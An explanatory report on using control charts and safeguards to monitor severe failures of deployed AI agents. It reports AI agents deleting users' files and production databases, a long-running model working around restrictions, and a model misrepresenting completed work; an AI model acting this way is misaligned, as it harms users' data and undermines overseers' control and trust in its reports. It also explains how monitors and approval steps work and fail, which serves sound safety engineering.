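If two severe failures occur 30 minutes apart while the agent is handling 4,000 tasks a day, the adjusted gap between them is 60 minutes, which is above the 36-minute limit. The g-chart gives the same result, because 83 tasks passed between the failures and its limit is 50. If heavy traffic makes the agent fail more often, for example by causing timeouts, the failure rate per task rises and the adjusted chart can still detect the increase.

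Correcting for workload can reverse a comparison. Waymo had the most disengagements of the four companies, 224 of 479, but the lowest rate, at 0.083 per thousand miles. Zoox had only 58, but its rate was about seven times as high. For the agent service, the uncorrected count still matters, because doubled traffic at the same failure rate harms twice as many customers.

### When the mix of tasks changes

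Even if the count leaves out read-only tasks, a shift in the mix of the remaining tasks can change the severe failure rate when some are much more dangerous than others. Suppose 90% of the agent service's tasks are easy, with a severe failure rate of 0.00005, and 10% are dangerous, with a rate of 0.00055. If the dangerous share rises to 30%, the overall rate doubles from 0.0001 to 0.0002 even though the agent has not changed.

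Hospitals have the same problem, because old and very ill patients are more likely to die after surgery than young and healthy ones. They use *risk-adjusted charts*, which compare each outcome with the risk expected for that case. *Dynamic Risk-Adjusted Monitoring of Time Between Events* applies the idea to gaps between oil pipeline accidents. It begins with a failure rate that can change as the system ages:

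λ(t) = γηt^(η−1),

where γ sets the general level and η above 1 means that failures become more frequent with time. Risk factors z1, z2 and so on then multiply this rate:

λ(t | z) = λ(t) · exp(β1z1 + β2z2 + …).

A coefficient β of 0.5 means that raising the factor by one unit multiplies the failure rate by e^0.5, or 1.65. Adding up the rate over time gives the expected number of failures, Λ(t) = γt^η · exp(β1z1 + β2z2 + …). If the last failure happened at time s, the chance that the next comes within a further time x is

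1 − exp(−[Λ(s + x) − Λ(s)]).

Setting this equal to α gives the lower limit for that gap. Each gap therefore has its own limit, which is shorter in dangerous conditions. With η = 1 and no risk factors, the result is an ordinary t-chart.

The study simulated a risk factor with values from 1 to 3 and designed the charts to average 200 points between false alarms. A chart that ignored the factor averaged 188 points when β was 0.5, but only 29 when β was 2, a value at which each one-unit increase in the factor multiplies the failure rate by 7.4. The chart that adjusted for the factor averaged 199 points when β was 0.5 and 197 when β was 2.

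The adjustment made less difference in the real data, which covered 2,789 US accidents from 2010 to 2017. Of the five factors, only whether the pipeline was onshore or offshore changed the estimated rate by more than 2%. This may be partly because the method gave each factor a single coefficient, so the result for the state where the accident happened depends on how the 46 states were numbered. The study charted the cost of each accident divided by the time since the previous one, and nine of the final 100 points signalled. Separate charts of time and cost showed that accidents had become cheaper, while the time between them was stable.

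The pipeline data describe conditions only when an accident occurred. An agent service can log the type of every task, including those that went well, so its adjustment is simpler. The operator adds up the expected risk of all the tasks in a gap. In a stable service, these totals follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and at α = 0.005 the chart signals when a total is 0.005 or less. For a gap of 40 tasks, the totals are:

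- with the usual 4 dangerous tasks, 36 × 0.00005 + 4 × 0.00055 = 0.004, a signal
- with 12 dangerous tasks, 28 × 0.00005 + 12 × 0.00055 = 0.008, no signal

A CUSUM designed to detect a doubling of the failure rate is just as easy to adjust. It still adds 0.693 for each failure, but subtracts 0.00005 for an easy task and 0.00055 for a dangerous one.

An operator should adjust only for facts settled before the agent started, such as the customer's request and the permissions granted. Suppose a new model starts running deletion commands where the old one moved files to a backup. If the chart counted every task with a deletion as dangerous, the new model's expected failure rate would rise, and the chart would hide the behaviour it should detect. The operator also needs enough failures to estimate each risk, but in 60 days the service would have only five or six from easy tasks and six or seven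 from dangerous ones.

### Model versions and tools as risk factors

The same kind of formula can include changes to the agent itself:

failure rate = p0 · exp(β1 · new model + β2 · new tool),

where each variable is 1 if the change applies and 0 if not. This is the kind of model that *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* suggests for judging whether a fix worked. The paper also includes factors for the document collection an agent searches and the way agents are connected, and it measures exposure in task-hours or tool calls.

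The paper also describes a model for failures that spread. Each component's error rate is its own baseline plus terms that depend on earlier errors in other components. In a simulation of a self-driving car's perception system, this model fitted better than models that treated the components as independent. An AI agent might similarly save a false note in shared memory and raise the failure rate of every agent that reads it. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) develops a way to estimate such models when the links between errors are unobserved.

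These methods need more data than one operator usually has. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, there is still no field repository that records agent failures together with exposure and details such as model version and tools. If the agent service had 12 severe failures in 60 days with the old model and 24 in 60 days with the new one, the 95% interval for the ratio of the new failure rate to the old would run from about 1 to 4. If a new tool had arrived halfway through each period, and the models were compared separately with and without it, each comparison would use half the failures and the interval would widen to between 0.75 and 5.3.

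### Fifty charts at once

Suppose an operator runs 50 types of agent, each as busy as the agent service and with the same baseline rate. A CUSUM with a threshold of 3.97 gives a false alarm every 1,000 days for one type. Fifty such charts give one every 20 days, or 18 a year. If two types really get worse in a year, nine alarms in ten will be false. Running several tests on one chart also adds false alarms, and Minitab runs three by default on a g-chart.

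Woodall finds no apparent solution except wider limits. With wider limits, detection takes much longer on a g-chart than on a CUSUM. Returning to one false alarm every 1,000 days across all 50 types would mean that each g-chart could signal only when two consecutive tasks of the same type fail. Detecting a doubling in one type would then take 34 years on average. For the CUSUM, the threshold rises from 3.97 to about 7.8, and the time to detect a doubling rises from 42 days to 91.

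The alternative is to pool failures of all types into one stream. The table compares the two approaches, using CUSUMs designed to detect a doubling of the failure rate, with the same overall false alarm rate.

| What gets worse | 50 separate CUSUMs | One pooled CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (false alarm) | 2.7 years | 2.7 years |
| One type fails twice as often | 91 days | 2 years |
| One type fails ten times as often | 7 days | 84 days |
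| All types fail twice as often | about a month | 2 days |

Pooling very quickly detects a change that affects all the types, such as a fault in the model they share. But when the rate of only one type doubles, the pooled rate rises by only 2%, and the chart takes almost as long to signal as it would to give a false alarm.

In their review of multivariate monitoring, Zwetsloot and colleagues similarly expect a pooled stream to work well if several rates rise together and poorly for the rarer kinds of event. If unauthorised file changes happen once in 10,000 tasks and destroyed databases once in a million, a tenfold rise in destroyed databases raises the combined rate by only 9%. The worst kinds of failure therefore need their own chart, even if few points will ever be plotted on it.

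More elaborate statistics do not necessarily speed up detection. The review simulated two event streams and compared two separate EWMA charts with one joint chart that accounts for the correlation between the streams. The separate charts detected the change faster in all 12 scenarios in which events became more frequent, even when the streams were correlated. In one scenario, they took 23 time units on average, compared with 57 for the joint chart. The joint chart was slower because it plots a point only after both streams have had an event. With 50 agent types, the wait for each point would average more than three weeks.

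Later methods avoid the delay. A 2021 chart by Zwetsloot and colleagues plots each event as it happens and shows which of the two streams caused a signal. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* argues that separate charts can overlook dependence between streams, and its chart was faster than the 2021 one in nearly all the scenarios tested. Both charts are designed for two streams, so neither can be applied to 50 as it stands.

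An operator with 50 busy agent types can run the separate charts and the pooled chart together. If the two approaches split the allowance for false alarms equally, every threshold rises by about 0.7. Detecting a doubling in one type then takes 100 days instead of 91, and detecting a general doubling takes about four hours longer. Marking each point on the pooled chart with its agent type helps an investigator see whether one type is responsible.

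If the 50 types instead share the original 2,000 tasks a day, each type has 40 tasks a day and one severe failure every 250 days. A CUSUM with a threshold of 3.97 would then take almost six years to detect a doubling in one type. Pooling the types is the only practical choice, preferably with a risk adjustment so that a shift towards the more dangerous types doesn't look like the agent getting worse.

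## Acting when each failure is costly

On average, about 17 severe failures happen before a CUSUM for the agent service signals that their rate has doubled. If each one destroys a customer's database, the operator can't wait for the signal before acting. Every severe failure needs its own response, and the chart only shows whether such failures have become more frequent.

### Two questions after a severe failure

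After a severe failure, the operator should immediately look for the cause, because it may still be active. Determining whether the failure rate has changed is a separate task that usually requires data from many failures.

Most evidence about the cause is in the agent's *trajectory*, the record of its reasoning, tool calls and their results. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out that many agent failures are visible only there. These failures are still hard to trace, because a bad decision may do no visible harm until many steps later and the record of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text). The operator should save the trajectory and a copy of the affected files before anyone restarts the agent.

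Replaying the task in an isolated copy of the environment can help show whether something in the situation triggered the failure. If the agent deletes the wrong folder in 15 of 20 replays, something did, and someone can probably fix it. If it never does so in 20 replays, the failure was probably a rarer slip, although the chance of it on that task could still be as high as 14%. However, when OpenAI replayed past misbehaviour for *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model did not always repeat it, because of randomness and because the reconstructed environment was not exact.

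A single failure is weak evidence about the failure rate unless that kind of failure should almost never happen. If the baseline is one failure in a million tasks, the service should have about one failure every 500 days, and a new model with the same rate would have only a 1.4% chance of a failure in its first week. Even one failure in that week is therefore a good reason to suspect that the new model is worse.

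### The danger of overreacting

Control charts exist partly to stop people from treating ordinary variation as if it had a special cause. The statistician W. Edwards Deming illustrated the danger by dropping marbles through a funnel aimed at a target. Moving the funnel after every drop to compensate for the last miss doubles the variance of where the marbles land. An operator who rewrites the agent's instructions after every severe failure may similarly make the agent less predictable. At 73 failures a year, the agent would soon have a long list of rules, each written for one event and some harmful to other tasks.

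The objection holds for adjustments like these, but not for containing the harm. Restoring the customer's data, stopping the agent and revoking its credentials are all worthwhile even if the failure rate has not changed. Repairing a broken tool is also worthwhile, because removing a known fault can lower the rate whether or not it had risen. But rolling back a model because it is more dangerous than the last one, or announcing that a fix has worked, requires evidence about the rate from a chart or a comparison.

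If an action would make sense even when the failure rate has not changed, there is no reason to wait for the chart to signal before taking it.

### Two cases from 2026

According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, GPT-5.6 Sol deleted much of the data on investor Matt Shumer's Mac on 10 July 2026 while working through Codex. Shumer stopped it partway. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes two developers with similar complaints. One lost the tables of a live database, and the other recovered the deleted files from backups.

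Six days after Shumer's loss, Codex's lead engineer, Thibault Sottiaux, explained the most common cause in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). Most of the deletions happened when the agent had full access to the computer, with no *sandbox* (an isolated area that limits what the agent can touch) and no automatic review of risky actions. The model tried to set HOME, which holds the location of the user's personal folder, to a temporary folder, and then deleted the personal folder by mistake.

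OpenAI later made Codex check the target of every deletion command and removed a way to enter full-access mode by accident, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), which relays a report in The Decoder. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* adds that OpenAI trained the model further to avoid destructive behaviour.

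None of this required knowing whether deletions had become more frequent. The public reports could not have shown that, because they did not include a count of tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* notes that OpenAI called such deletions extremely rare. Earlier models had done similar things. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user describes losing about 700 GB to an agent running GPT-5.4. OpenAI's simulation and internal monitoring gave better evidence of a changed rate, since both found more level 3 actions than with GPT-5.5.

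The patch also dealt with only one cause. The developer who lost the database tables posted a message in which the model said it had mistakenly run destructive tests, and a check on file deletions might not have stopped those tests. Another company's model made a similar mistake with a home folder, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*. After fixing one cause, an operator needs the chart to see how often the remaining causes produce failures.

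In the other case, OpenAI paused its staff's limited use of a model built to work alone for long periods. The model had sometimes worked around restrictions, which OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed. OpenAI built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access.

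A control chart could not have prompted this pause. The model was new and worked for much longer than its predecessors, so there was no suitable baseline, and OpenAI gives no figure for how often the incidents happened. Pausing also caused fairly little disruption, because only some staff were using the model.

OpenAI reports no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after access resumed, but it does not say how many sessions that covers. By the rule of three, even 1,000 clean sessions would be consistent with a rate as high as one in 333.

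### What a doubling costs before the signal

The expected loss before a signal is the average number of failures before it times the average cost of each. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, a bug report about GPT-6 Sol, lasertiger says that a task that began as a server reboot cost more than $10,000. The table assumes $10,000 per failure for the agent service after its failure rate doubles. Half of the loss would have happened without the doubling, so the last column counts only the failures that the doubling added.

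| Chart | Time between false alarms | Time to detect the doubling | Failures before the signal | Total loss | Loss due to the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g-chart, limit of 50 tasks | 2.7 years | 251 days | 100 | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Multi-failure chart, r = 3 | 2.7 years | 90 days | 36 | $360,000 | $180,000 |
| Multi-failure chart, r = 5 | 2.7 years | 55 days | 22 | $220,000 | $110,000 |
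| Weekly p-chart | 16 months | 46 days | 18 | $180,000 | $90,000 |
| CUSUM, threshold of 3.97 | 2.7 years | 42 days | 17 | $170,000 | $85,000 |

An operator should replace the g-chart with a CUSUM, which saves $415,000 each time the failure rate doubles and costs almost nothing. Better charts would add little after that, because strong evidence of a doubling takes about a dozen failures on any chart.

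The CUSUM signals after 17 failures. If each failure costs $100, the damage by then is $1,700, and the operator can reasonably rely on the chart. If each costs $1 million, the damage is $17 million, and no chart signals soon enough.

### When a safeguard is worth more than a faster chart

A safeguard reduces losses every day, whereas a faster chart helps only after the rate has risen. Suppose a safeguard prevents a share s of severe failures. In a year it prevents s × 365 days' worth of ordinary failures. A chart that detects a doubling D days sooner prevents D days' worth of the extra failures, and after a doubling the extra failures are as frequent as the ordinary ones were. With one doubling a year, the safeguard is therefore worth more when

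s × 365 > D.

The cost per failure cancels out when comparing a safeguard with a better chart. Moving from the g-chart to the CUSUM gives D = 209, so a safeguard has to prevent 57% of failures to match it. Moving from the CUSUM to an impossible chart that detects a doubling of the failure rate instantly gives D = 42, so a safeguard that prevents 12% of failures is worth more than any further improvement in charting. This comparison understates the safeguard's value, because the safeguard would also prevent some of the extra failures after a doubling.

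The cost per failure matters again when the operator weighs the safeguard's benefit against its cost. At $10,000 per failure, the stable service loses $2,000 a day, or $730,000 a year.

An *approval step* makes the agent ask a person before a risky action. If 5% of tasks involve such an action, there are 100 requests a day, and each takes a minute of someone's time, which costs $1. If the approvals prevent half of all severe failures, they save $1,000 a day and cost $100. At $500 per failure, they would save only $50 a day, which is less than they cost. Approvals may also prevent fewer than half of the failures. With one harmful request every five days, a reviewer would see about one in 500, and people who approve hundreds of harmless requests tend to stop reading them.

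Reversible actions avoid this problem because they don't depend on anyone paying attention. *The blast radius principle* (2026), a practitioner's article on destructive commands, advises moving files somewhere recoverable instead of deleting them, then checking what moved. It argues that a command that could wipe a home folder "deserves a different mechanism, not a more careful glance". If restoring data takes an hour of work and costs $500, the same 17 failures before a CUSUM signal cost $8,500 instead of $170,000. The failures still happen, so the chart gets as many points as before. Reversibility does not help when an agent leaks data or sends an email, since nobody can take those back.

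*Limited permissions*, such as read-only access, are best when few tasks need the dangerous ability. But users can switch limits off for convenience, as they had in most of the Codex deletions. Safeguards can also interrupt too much. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of its monitor for the long-running model conservative, and has been tuning it since to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

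All three safeguards work before or during the damage, which matters because agents are fast. Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*. That is more than 450 files a second, so at best a person watching could have saved some of them.

### Sorting failures by severity

A team can respond immediately to every severe failure only if there are few of them and someone separates them from the rest. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) adapts failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which engineers in aerospace and medical devices use to rank possible faults. The paper's system scores each finding by its severity, how likely it is to recur and how much of the monitored system it affects. It then assigns the finding one of four levels, based on a US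 military safety standard, and the level determines the response.

| Level | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| L1, catastrophic | The whole process is compromised | Stop automated processing and escalate immediately |
| L2, critical | Results are materially wrong or miss something important | A person reviews the work before anyone relies on it |
| L3, marginal | Results are worse but usable | Check a sample periodically |
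| L4, negligible | Almost no effect | Handle automatically or defer |

Boston and colleagues tried this on an early-stage agent that performs a step in financial audits, using 220 runs on synthetic documents. Fixed rules sent 10,210 L3 findings to automated tracking and 243 L2 findings to people, which cut the number of findings people had to review by a factor of 43.

The method can sort only what the monitors detect. Boston and colleagues planted errors in some documents, but the monitors could not tell those runs from the clean ones because integration defects in the system hid the errors. The system also had more than one critical finding per run. An agent at that stage needs repairs, and g-charts and t-charts become useful only once critical failures are rare.

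For the agent service, L1 and L2 events roughly correspond to severe failures. Each one gets an immediate response and a point on the chart. L3 events are frequent enough for an ordinary p-chart and may also give early warning of severe failures.

### Near misses as earlier evidence

A *near miss* is an event that could have become a severe failure but didn't, such as a deletion that a safeguard blocked. In one of OpenAI's replays, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out before it ran. Near misses and minor failures are much more common than severe failures, so a chart of them gains points faster.

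Suppose near misses at the agent service are 30 times as frequent as severe failures, or six a day, and the rates of both double at the same time. A CUSUM on near misses still needs about 17 events to signal, but they arrive in 1.4 days instead of 42. False alarms also come 30 times as often, about once a month. Raising the threshold to about 7.3 brings them back to one in 2.7 years but lengthens detection to 2.8 days. That is still a fifteenth of the original time, and only about one severe failure would happen before the signal instead of 17.

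If near misses rise by only 17% when severe failures double, a CUSUM of near misses designed to detect that smaller rise still accumulates evidence about as fast as a CUSUM of severe failures. But a 17% rise could easily come from a slightly stricter grader or a few new customers. The main difficulty is knowing whether a change in near misses reflects a change in severe failures.

Workplace safety experts have argued for decades over whether reducing minor accidents also prevents severe ones. In 1931 the insurance investigator Herbert Heinrich proposed that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Many safety programmes were based on the conclusion that reducing minor accidents would reduce deaths in proportion. The safety engineer Fred Manuele objected that nobody can check Heinrich's original records and that severe accidents often have different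 causes from minor ones. For example, BP's injury rates had been improving before the 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people. An independent panel found that the company had mistaken the improvement for evidence that its industrial processes were safe.

Other evidence supports Heinrich in part. In 2018 Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore analysed 13 years of records from more than 25,000 US mining establishments. Those with more injuries were more likely to have a death, and the link was stronger for more serious injuries, although the pattern depended on how the researchers classified severity. This shows that dangerous sites tend to have more accidents of many kinds. But an operator's chart relies on injuries and deaths rising together at one site after a change, which the study doesn't show.

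The audit test gives little support for using marginal findings to track critical ones. It had 42 marginal findings for each critical one, a ratio similar to Heinrich's. But most of the marginal findings came from defects that did not change between runs, and the monitors that reported them gave almost the same results each time. Their coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.02, compared with 1.25 for the monitors that found the critical problems. A chart of the marginal findings would have been nearly flat while the critical ones varied widely.

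OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented what work it had completed about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 in simulated ChatGPT conversations, but took more level 3 actions in simulated coding tasks. An operator who had used false claims of success as an early warning would have expected the new model to be safer. The two results come from different kinds of use, so they are not a clean test of whether one measure predicts the other.

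Near misses are a more reliable indicator of severe failures when both have the same cause and differ only in luck or in whether a safeguard worked. If an agent tries to delete a folder outside its project, chance largely determines whether the folder is empty or holds a customer's records, so harmless and severe deletions should become more frequent together. OpenAI suspects that Sol's severe actions come partly from its greater persistence, so attempts to get around a block may also be worth counting. Exaggerated progress reports are a much weaker indicator of deleted data.

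An operator can check the link between near misses and severe failures by looking back from each severe failure to see whether the same kind of action had appeared among the near misses. If it rarely had, the near-miss chart isn't tracking the risk of severe failures. Where the link holds, near misses still supply data when good safeguards make severe failures rarer. If an approval step blocks 90% of dangerous deletions, the chart of severe failures gets a tenth as many points, but a chart of attempted deletions still includes every attempt.

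### Charting size as well as frequency

A g-chart counts a deleted test folder and a destroyed production database equally, provided both meet the severity threshold. If an operator gives agents wider permissions, failures may become far more damaging without becoming more frequent, and the g-chart will not signal the change.

*Time between events and amplitude* (TBEA) charts combine the gap T before each event with the event's size X. They plot a statistic that rises when the gap gets shorter or the event gets larger (Scagliarini, 2025, *Non-Parametric Time Between Events and Amplitude Methods for Monitoring Drought Characteristics*). The earliest version, from Wu and colleagues in 2009, used the ratio X/T. Later versions first divide X and T by their averages in a stable process, so that neither dominates because of its units.

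The choice of formula affects which failures look alarming. Suppose the agent service's average gap is 10,000 tasks and its average failure costs $10,000. The table compares three published formulas, where X′ is the failure's cost divided by the average cost and T′ is the gap divided by the average gap.

| Failure | X′ | T′ | X′ − T′ | X′/T′ | X′ + 1/T′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 loss after 5,000 tasks | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 8 | 6 |
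| $500 loss after 38 tasks | 0.05 | 0.0038 | 0.05 | 13 | 263 |

The ratio and the last formula both rank the $500 loss as worse because the gap before it was so short. The difference ranks the $40,000 loss as worse, so it suits an operator who cares mostly about total damage.

Setting limits for these statistics normally requires knowing the distributions of both gap and size. The sizes of agent failures are hard to model, since one destroyed database can cost more than all the other failures in a year. Scagliarini therefore uses methods that assume no particular distribution. One of them scores an event +1 if its gap is shorter than the median and its size is above the median, −1 if both comparisons are reversed, and 0 otherwise. An EWMA then averages the scores. With Scagliarini's settings, the limit works out to about 0.34, and a chart starting from zero signals after six consecutive scores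 of +1.

This method is robust but slow. If severe failures doubled at the agent service and their sizes stayed the same, the average score would rise only to 0.25, still below the limit, so a signal would require a chance run of high scores. The scores also ignore how far a loss exceeds the median, so a $20,000 failure and a $2 million failure can get the same score.

Scagliarini applied these charts to droughts in Bologna between 1901 and 2022, treating each month with a drought index of −1 or lower as an event. Of two other charts designed to detect changes in the ratio X′/T′, one detected four changes and the other three. In simulations, their false alarm rates were about 0.2%, slightly under the 0.27% target. Because the data were monthly and the median gap in the baseline period was one month, no later gap could be shorter than the median.

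For most agent services, a g-chart with a chart of the cost of each failure below it is easier to interpret than a combined statistic, because the two charts show separately whether failures are becoming more frequent or more expensive. A TBEA chart makes more sense when failures are numerous and their costs are recorded consistently.

### Choosing a chart

The best chart depends mainly on the number of severe failures per day, which is the baseline rate multiplied by the daily number of tasks. The table shows the time needed to detect a doubling of the failure rate, assuming the operator accepts about one false alarm every 2.7 years.

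With 20 or more severe failures a day, a daily p-chart detects a doubling of the failure rate within a day or two. With about two a day, a CUSUM takes a week. With one every five days, a CUSUM takes six weeks, and adding a g-chart helps catch very large rises. With one every 50 days, a g-chart with α = 0.05 would take most of a year to detect a doubling, but only about 12 days to detect a tenfold rise. Charting failures that are rarer still is not useful.

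If near misses share causes with severe failures, an operator can also look up the near-miss rate in the table. At 200 tasks a day, with one severe failure per 10,000 tasks and near misses 30 times as frequent, a CUSUM of near misses would detect a doubling of their rate in less than three weeks.

| Severe failure rate | 200 tasks a day | 2,000 tasks a day | 20,000 tasks a day | 200,000 tasks a day |
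|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | CUSUM (1 week) | Daily p-chart (1–2 days) | Daily p-chart (1 day) | Daily p-chart (1 day) |
| 1 in 1,000 | CUSUM and g-chart (6 weeks) | CUSUM (1 week) | Daily p-chart (1–2 days) | Daily p-chart (1 day) |
| 1 in 10,000 | g-chart, for large rises only | CUSUM and g-chart (6 weeks) | CUSUM (1 week) | Daily p-chart (1–2 days) |
| 1 in 100,000 | None | g-chart, for large rises only | CUSUM and g-chart (6 weeks) | CUSUM (1 week) |
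| 1 in 1,000,000 | None | None | g-chart, for large rises only | CUSUM and g-chart (6 weeks) |
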